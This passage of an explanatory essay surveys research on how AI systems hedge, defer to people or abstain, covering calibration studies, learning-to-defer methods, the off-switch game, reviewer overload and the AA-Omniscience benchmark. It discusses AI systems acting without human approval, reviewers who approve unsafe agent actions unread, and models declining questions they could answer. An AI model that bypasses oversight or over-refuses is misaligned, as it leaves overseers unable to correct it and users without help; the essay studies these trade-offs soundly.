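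Testing calibration requires cases that someone has resolved, and most lease disputes never reach a court. A chatbot that is well calibrated on the disputes that reach court may be badly calibrated on the rest.

### How well hedges track errors

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. The researchers asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a crucial detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters marked the replies against an answer key and coded wording such as "I think" or "might" as a hedge.

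Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges were somewhat informative. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Based on the published percentages, a reader who rejected every hedged answer would have thrown out about 72 right answers along with 128 wrong ones, and lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

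Among the questions the models answered, removing the detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the shortened questions and guessed on the others. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

The 75.3% probably overstates the problem somewhat. Raters counted "likely" and "generally" as unhedged, and the prompt asked the models to be concise, which may have reduced hedging. The raters also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies before the analysis. They tested no proprietary models.

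Hedges could still help regular users if each model used its phrases consistently. If one model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, its users could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models across 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in sentences containing it. They estimated that confidence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted the sentence, a method that misses errors the model repeats across samples.

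The researchers then used each phrase's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who learned from history questions how much confidence GPT-5's "I think" indicates could therefore misread it on medical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the average confidence behind its phrases varied very little, so its choice of phrase conveyed almost nothing about its confidence.

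Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets. Much of that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

### What readers do with stated doubt

Small differences in how an answer is phrased can greatly change how often readers rely on it. In a trivia experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Even the similar phrases "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm quite sure" had reliance rates of 52% and 92%.

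Readers are poor at spotting errors when answers aren't deliberately worded to show the model's confidence. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people reading the ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

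The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Readers had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, and across these experiments they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

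Hedges in an AI's answers improved people's own answers in an experiment where they could look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of those groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

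| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges clearly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, while the differences for impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Hedging reduced overreliance but did not end it. On questions the AI got wrong, people without the AI still did much better than people who saw either kind of hedge.

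Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether that answer was wrong. The gain most likely came from hedges making people more careful. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The sender of the Japanese letter could take the same warning just as seriously but could not act on it without help.

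Extra caution also paid off because the AI was wrong half the time. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If the same effects applied to a system that is right nine times in ten, random hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 9 percentage points:

0.9 × (83.1 − 94.8) + 0.1 × (48.0 − 32.8) ≈ −9.

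Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that draws on this experiment, also suggests stating confidence as a number, such as "I am 60% confident that...". Kim and colleagues didn't test numeric expressions. The guidance warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's actual users.

A follow-up suggests that how uncertainty is shown matters a good deal. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight questions from the same medical collection and used many of the same measures (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026). One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

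None of these displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step lowered the share of answers on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, perhaps because the detail made it look as if somebody had already checked the answer. The doubt appeared as numbers and graphics and came from GPT-4o-mini's own, often overconfident estimates, so this wasn't an exact replication. The result for "I'm not sure, but..." still stands, though it may not extend to other kinds of hedge.

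### Hedging when the reader cannot check

Most of these experiments concern facts a reader could look up. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to the case where outputs can't be checked. In its puzzle, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks it out and places it on a board the person usually can't see. The 210 participants judged recorded moves and chose how they would respond.

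Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of wrong moves and told right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages with wrong moves. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of right ones. They caught errors about as well as people who could see the board.

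Those hedges worked because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and used that knowledge to place them. Nobody has that knowledge when an output cannot be checked. When the researchers instead placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.55, people deferred to the warnings without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

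A single case can't show that a model hedges badly. If a chatbot tells a tenant that a clause in her lease is "probably" unenforceable and a court upholds the clause, the chatbot wasn't strictly wrong, because "probably" allowed for that outcome. Readers would need many decided cases to distinguish a model that hedges well from one that hedges at random.

Critics of hedging also expect readers to stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) offers some evidence from 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. After an answer that expressed doubt, users were only slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation instead of carrying on (a ratio of 1.10), or to dispute the answer (1.04). Grok expressed doubt in 62% of its answers, which is too often to direct readers' attention to the few worst ones.

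This evidence only weakly supports the claim that readers skip hedges. Someone who left the chat to check a claim elsewhere would look the same as someone who ignored the warning, and hedged answers may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The experiments were too short to show whether people get used to warnings over months of use.

A further objection is that one phrase can cover both ignorance and disagreement. A chatbot might say "I'm not sure" about the year a village library opened, which calls for a look at the library's records, and about which sibling should have the piano, which calls for a conversation among the siblings. Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the AI had hedged. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because its sources conflicted. Ten attributed the hedge to the difficulty of the question, and a few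 suspected that the AI was avoiding liability. Models may also fail to hedge where people disagree most. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which models took strong positions on questions with no consensus.

These objections apply mainly to general hedges. With a specific hedge, the reader learns which assumption the answer depends on, and she can often check that assumption even if she can't check the answer. The chatbot could tell the tenant that the clause is probably unenforceable, but that this assumes her landlord doesn't live in the building. She needs no legal training to know whether he does. It could also mention that it worded the condolence letter formally because it assumed the sender had never met the family. If she has known them for years, she can correct it.

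People can find out that a specific hedge is wrong. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the answer depends on where the landlord lives, and a lawyer says it doesn't, the chatbot's developers can record the mistake. A specific hedge also shows whether the chatbot lacks a fact or the courts disagree. "I don't know when your lease began" and "courts have ruled both ways on this" point the tenant to different next steps.

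Models rarely say how they interpreted an incomplete question unless prompted. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, only 27 of 471 answers to the shortened questions named the assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing. The puzzle experiment gives some reason to think saying so would help, since part of the improvement there came from precise descriptions that showed people how the AI had understood them.

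Naming an assumption can't reveal every error. Even if the sender confirms that she has never met the family, the letter may still contain a phrase that offends them. A long list of assumptions could also become boilerplate, or reassure people as the step-by-step scores seem to have done. Developers could test for this by planting errors, some caused by a false assumption and some not, and comparing how many of each kind readers catch with and without the specific hedge.

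## Handing the question to a person

Deferral passes the question to somebody who might do better, such as a tenant's housing lawyer, while a hedge leaves the decision with a reader who may have no way to check the answer. To defer well, a system has to estimate both the person's reliability and its own.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an algorithm that does this. Their model can decide a case or output PASS, which sends the case to a human decision-maker. Older systems with a reject option paid a fixed price for each rejection. Madras and colleagues replaced that price with the person's own loss on the case, so training minimises

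(model's loss on cases it decides) + (person's loss on cases it passes) + (cost of asking × number of cases passed).

One example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. If it went only by its own confidence, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but it should decide them itself if the doctor is even worse at them. If the person's reliability is the same on every case, the method reduces to ordinary rejection, with a fixed penalty each time the model abstains.

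Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a simple training procedure.

1. Collect past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer the expert gave.
2. Give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers.
3. On each case, train it to raise the score of the correct answer. If the expert was right, train it to raise the score of "defer" too.
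4. In use, pass the case to the expert whenever "defer" scores at least as high as every answer.

They prove that the ideal result of this training is the best possible rule, which defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If asking has a cost, measured in errors, the rule becomes

defer when P(model right) ≤ P(expert right) − cost of asking.

When asking is free, the penalty λ from Chow's rule drops out, because an error does the same harm whoever makes it.

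Suppose a law centre counts each question to its lawyer as a tenth of an error. Its chatbot should then ask the lawyer only when the lawyer's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points higher than its own. On one kind of lease clause, the chatbot is right 70% of the time and the lawyer 90%, so the chatbot should ask. On a local bylaw, the chatbot is right 50% of the time and the lawyer 55%, so the chatbot answers, although it might do better to tell the tenant that nobody at the centre knows. The rule lacks that option because Madras and colleagues assume that someone must decide every case.

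### Why uncheckable questions leave the router without data

The procedure requires both the correct answer and the expert's answer for every training case. Such records are scarce even for questions with known answers. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions, so they simulated the human decision-makers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of expert decisions needed by predicting each expert's missing decisions from a few past ones, as few as two per category in some tests. But its experts were also simulated, each always right on certain categories, and the method still requires correct answers to determine which past decisions were right.

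When nobody knows the correct answers, the error rates of both the AI and the person are unknown. Suppose a chatbot and a lawyer answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about leases and disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, but it could be the chatbot every time or the lawyer every time. They could also both be wrong on any of the other 80. The developer therefore can't tell from the number of disagreements which of the two should decide.

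Treating the lawyer's answers as the answer key would only hide the problem, because she would then be right 100% of the time by definition. The router would learn to predict when the chatbot would disagree with her, whether or not she was actually right, and would send her a question whenever disagreement was likely enough to justify the cost of asking.

### The off-switch game

Even when its error rates are unknown, a system might have a reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it.

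Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The table compares the robot's options, assuming the judge is equally accurate on good and bad actions.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Ask a judge who is right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−2) = 0.04 |
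| Ask a judge who guesses | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 |

A perfect judge allows the action only when it would turn out well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a judge is never worse than the robot's other choices, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The advantage shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. In this example, she must be right more than 57% of the time for asking to be better than doing nothing. Asking a judge who guesses is worse than doing nothing, because she approves the action half the time and the action loses value on average.

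A judge who approves nearly everything is worse still. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people accepted 78% of wrong moves. If the judge approved 78% of all actions, right or wrong, asking her would be worth 0.78 × (−0.2) = −0.16.

The judge also has to improve as the robot does. If the chance of a good outcome rises from 60% to 80%, acting without asking is worth 0.4, while asking the judge who is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.32. Asking her is better only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

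They also derive a formula for the gain from asking, assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction).

S is the average increase in the human's chance of approving an action as the action gets more valuable. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she can't tell good actions from bad ones, her approval doesn't depend on their value, so S is 0 and asking her can't help, however unsure the robot is.

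In the paper's main model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That doesn't suit uncheckable outputs, where someone could miss a fatal error in a lift's weight limit as easily as a trivial one, though it may suit a choice between two restaurants. The game also concerns uncertainty about what the human wants, which she may well know. The tenant knows whether she wants to move out, but she could still be unsure whether the clause is enforceable.

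### When each side has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

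| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The payoff is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1.

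A better plan is for the AI to run old code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and to ask only about modern code. The user then knows that any request is about modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The whole plan averages 1.75, which is 0.75 more than requiring approval every time. The AI therefore does best by sometimes acting without permission, even though both sides want the same thing and the user reasons perfectly.

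Giving the user more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user sees either the first digit of the version number or the full number. When she sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to ask about both types of code, which is worth 1. The best plan when she sees the full number is to ask about only one type, which is worth 4/3.

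If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the file example, a user who knew the type of code would run it only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an average of 2. This suggests that explanations could make deferral more useful. The chatbot that drafted the condolence letter could translate each sentence back into English, and the sender could combine that with what she knows of the family. But she would have to trust the translation, which she can't check either. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no downside. They prove that when the AI can send only limited messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less.

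### Learners that ask for help

The off-switch games involve a single decision, whereas a working system makes thousands and can learn from the help it gets. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner for which every decision carries some chance of irreparable harm. The chances of avoiding harm at each step multiply, so a system that is 99.9% safe per step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Trial and error is too dangerous, but the learner can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

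They first prove a discouraging result. In the worst case, a learner that asks on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Two conditions together make success possible. The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

|safety of the mentor's action here − safety of the mentor's action from there| ≤ L × distance between the two situations,

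where L is a constant. The mentor's way of deciding must also be simple enough to learn. Under these conditions, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor falls towards zero over time, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner that must also earn rewards. Its guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If each situation takes n numbers to describe, the upper bound on the learner's average shortfall after T decisions shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many decisions. This is the worst case, and a real learner might do much better.

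*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses pessimism instead of a measure of similarity. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most likely models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor's plan looks much better than its own, and always asks when its own worst case is zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less. Running it would take an impractical amount of computation except with very simple models.

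None of these results requires a perfect mentor, but all of them judge the learner by comparison with the mentor. A learner that signed a ruinous mortgage would do as well as the mentor if the mentor would have signed it too. The guarantees therefore protect people only where the mentor already knows how to stay safe. In addition, the learners studied by Plaut and colleagues ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, but a familiar question can still be uncheckable. A bank's chatbot may answer questions about ten-year mortgages every day without anyone learning whether its answers are good.

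The mentors in these papers choose an action themselves, which can be much easier than judging someone else's. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself. The sender of the condolence letter can't safely approve a Japanese draft, but she could write a good letter in English.

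### How people decide deferred cases

Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate a person's error rate from decisions she made without AI. Experiments suggest that her error rate changes when she knows an AI has abstained.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of patients struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They first worked alone. For the later cases, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. The table covers the conditions on which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong.

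| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% shows automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deferral brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed many more necessary treatments than when they worked alone. The difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments probably isn't.

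Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it wasn't. They could also see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from pneumonia. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among those who had used them. Training might therefore help, though the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

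The study's conditions favoured deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. A system whose answers cannot be checked would have no known answers to guide it and would probably make worse choices about what to withhold.

A deferral message can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using 80 photographs on which an AI had deferred. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw it without a deferral message were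 right only 41.9% of the time.

Unlike the clinicians, these people saw one question at a time, so they couldn't compare the AI's silence on one question with its answers to others and mistake the silence for a hint. The gain was also small where it mattered most, on photographs the AI had misjudged. People who didn't see its prediction were right about half the time on these, no better than chance. Volunteers labelling the wider collection had agreed with the consensus answer 96% of the time. The two groups and sets of photographs differed, but the gap suggests that an average error rate can be badly misleading when a system defers only the hard cases.

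### How much people add to a stronger AI

Deferral raises accuracy only if people are right on some of the questions the AI gets wrong and the system can find those questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested both conditions by comparing GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on tasks ranging from reading long documents to detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, and the majority of the people were right on 49.9%. The best router, which used the confidence of both to choose between their answers, reached 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

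The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual router found few of these questions because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved mostly by copying the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a rise that could be due to chance.

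Splitting some questions into smaller ones and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about worked better. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on low-confidence questions about long texts, which is encouraging for the firm with three thousand emails. But on the deception tasks, accuracy fell to zero. The AI had split the conversations by topic, asking, for example, about the gardening advice they contained, and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

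The participants weren't experts, and specialists might add much more on technical questions. On deception, people were better than the AI at noticing social manipulation but worse at spotting technical threats. A router that recognised those types of problem might do better than one based on confidence.

### When reviewers have too much to review

A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for the limits of human attention. Bondi and colleagues set their system to defer on about 1% of images. They estimated that a conservation project would then have about 1,000 images a month to review, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. If the system deferred on 30% of images, review would take about 90 hours at ten seconds per image.

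A reviewer with too many questions has to skip some or rush them all. Suppose a lawyer reviews actions like the one in the off-switch example. She is right 90% of the time when she reads carefully and 60% when she spends a third as long. A careful review is worth 0.46 and a hurried one 0.04. In the time it takes her to do 20 careful reviews, worth 9.2 in total, she could do 60 hurried ones, worth 2.4. If 60 requests arrive and she has only that much time, the system would do better to drop 40 than to have her skim them all.

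AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, raise the same problem when they pause for approval before deleting a file or sending an email. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking. If 95 of 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 95, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 100, including the five harmful ones. Developers could plant a few harmful proposals in a safe test environment and count how many of them reviewers reject. This test would reveal careless approval, but not harms that even a careful reviewer couldn't recognise.

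### When the person cannot check either

If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, asking a person to approve it adds no information. A handover can still be useful if the person does something other than judge the answer.

A person may have the right to decide a question, whatever she knows. Three siblings who own a piano should settle who gets it because it is theirs to give, and an AI that leaves the choice to them isn't relying on their accuracy. Putting a named person in charge of a factual question is less straightforward. It gives others someone to question and may make her more careful, but it works only if she can refuse to decide or demand more information. Otherwise her approval makes an unchecked answer look checked, and she takes the blame for an error she couldn't have caught. Developers should also keep her decision out of the training data, since the fallback is meant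 to exclude that kind of approval.

Handing over a question can also delay the decision, which helps if the answer will soon be easier to check. If a court will rule next month on a clause like the tenant's, it may be better for her to wait before acting on the chatbot's advice, but the couple can't wait ten years to choose a mortgage. In the off-switch example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth up to 0.6, so a delay is worthwhile if it loses less than that.

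The person may be able to consult others. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, which raises the value of asking from 0.04 to 0.11. Adding judges doesn't help if they are all guessing, and experts are rarely independent. They may also be answering different questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts using shared instructions. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews traced the differences to distinct clinical philosophies, such as putting immediate safety first or keeping the patient engaged, so adding more psychiatrists wouldn't necessarily resolve them. The person deciding is still better off knowing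 that the experts disagree, and why, than seeing only their average.

Finally, she can choose an option she can undo. The user who can't tell whether a piece of code will delete the right files can have the AI move the files to a recoverable folder first. The couple could fix their mortgage rate for two years instead of ten, then decide again with more information. If a small trial lowers the payoff by 0.1 and reveals whether the action in the off-switch example is good, running the trial first is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. That is nearly as good as asking a perfect judge, and nobody has to assess the action in advance. But the trial must be safe if it fails, and someone must be able to tell if it fails. The condolence letter doesn't allow such a trial, because the sender can't take it back and an offended family may never tell her.

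## What usefulness is lost

When a system abstains or defers, it withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a system would get 700 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but it answers only the 500 it is most confident about and gets 10% of those wrong. The 500 answers it withholds would have included 250 right ones and 250 wrong ones.

| | Answers all 1,000 | Answers 500 |
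|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 450 |
| Wrong | 300 | 50 |
| Withheld | 0 | 500 |

Abstaining avoids 250 errors and lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. It also leads to 250 cases of over-abstention, in which the system declines a question it would have answered correctly. That is more than a third of the right answers it could have given.

### When the trade is worth making

Answering every question gives 700 right answers and 300 errors, while answering only 500 questions gives 450 right answers and 50 errors. Suppose each right answer scores 1 point and each error subtracts a penalty. The break-even penalty is the number of right answers lost by abstaining divided by the number of errors avoided, which is 250/250, or 1. Abstaining is therefore better if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. With a penalty of 3, answering everything scores 700 − 900 = −200, and answering 500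 scores 450 − 150 = 300. With a penalty of 0.5, answering everything is better, by 550 to 425.

A system can gain overall by withholding answers and still withhold too many. Suppose 200 of the withheld answers each had an 80% chance of being right, and the other 300 each had a 30% chance. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Chow's threshold is 75%, so the system should have given the first 200 answers. They would have added 160 − 3 × 40 = 40 points, for a total of 340.

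These scores count an abstention as 0. If its real value to the person who gets no answer is v, answering is the better choice when

p > (λ + v) / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 and abstaining has no value (v = 0), the confidence threshold for answering is the usual 75%. If the tenant can easily call a housing lawyer, v might be 0.4, which raises the threshold to 85%. If she must reply to her landlord tonight and getting no answer would hurt her as much as a right answer would help, v is −1 and the threshold drops to 50%.

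The threshold can move either way when answers can't be checked. Uncaught errors raise λ, but there may be nobody better to ask if the AI declines, which lowers v. The couple, for example, will still have to pick a mortgage if the chatbot doesn't help them.

The tradeoff between abstaining and attempting a task is easiest to judge when failure is obvious. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, argues in its benchmark announcement *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in tasks such as coding new features. A reader who accepts a made-up fact may never find out, whereas a programmer who runs faulty code often sees it fail and has lost a few minutes.

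### What AA-Omniscience measures

The benchmark has become a common way to compare how models handle this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models are told that declining is better than being wrong, then answer from memory, without web search. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

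The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

This is the score behind Chow's rule with a penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The company also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partially right + not attempted).

The figure's denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. This makes the figure different from risk and from the hallucination rate that Zhang and colleagues use, which is a share of all questions.

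In the 1,000-question example, both versions of the system have an index of 40, but the hallucination rate is 100% for the version that answers everything and 9% for the version that answers 500. Someone who saw only one of these measures would think either that nothing had changed (from the index) or that holding back had solved the problem (from the hallucination rate).

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it could answer correctly. If the cautious version withheld another 200 right answers, it would have 250 right, 50 wrong and 700 withheld. Its hallucination rate would fall from 9% to 7%, but its index would also fall, from 40 to 20, so the two figures need to be read together.

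MiniCPM5-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%, before the company changed the questions in October 2026. The model had an index of −1 and declined the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Together, the hallucination rate and the index imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right.

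One user who saw the result asked on the model's web page how the model could beat the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenBMB replied that small models can get such figures by often refusing to answer or admitting ignorance, and that people should read the figures alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same family, answered more questions correctly but scored worse. It attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the full set correctly, for an index of −12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That ranking is fair by the benchmark's own standard, because the larger model was wrong on most of the questions it attempted. But a model that always declined would score 0, which beats both models and would have placed fourth among 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

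### What the leading models give up

In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows three leading models on the new set. The counts of right and wrong answers are per 1,000 questions and are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The last two columns show the models' scores under higher penalties, on the same scale as the index.

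| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index (penalty 1) | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It ties with Gemini 4 Argon on the index, although it gives about ten times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores barely higher than a model that never answers.

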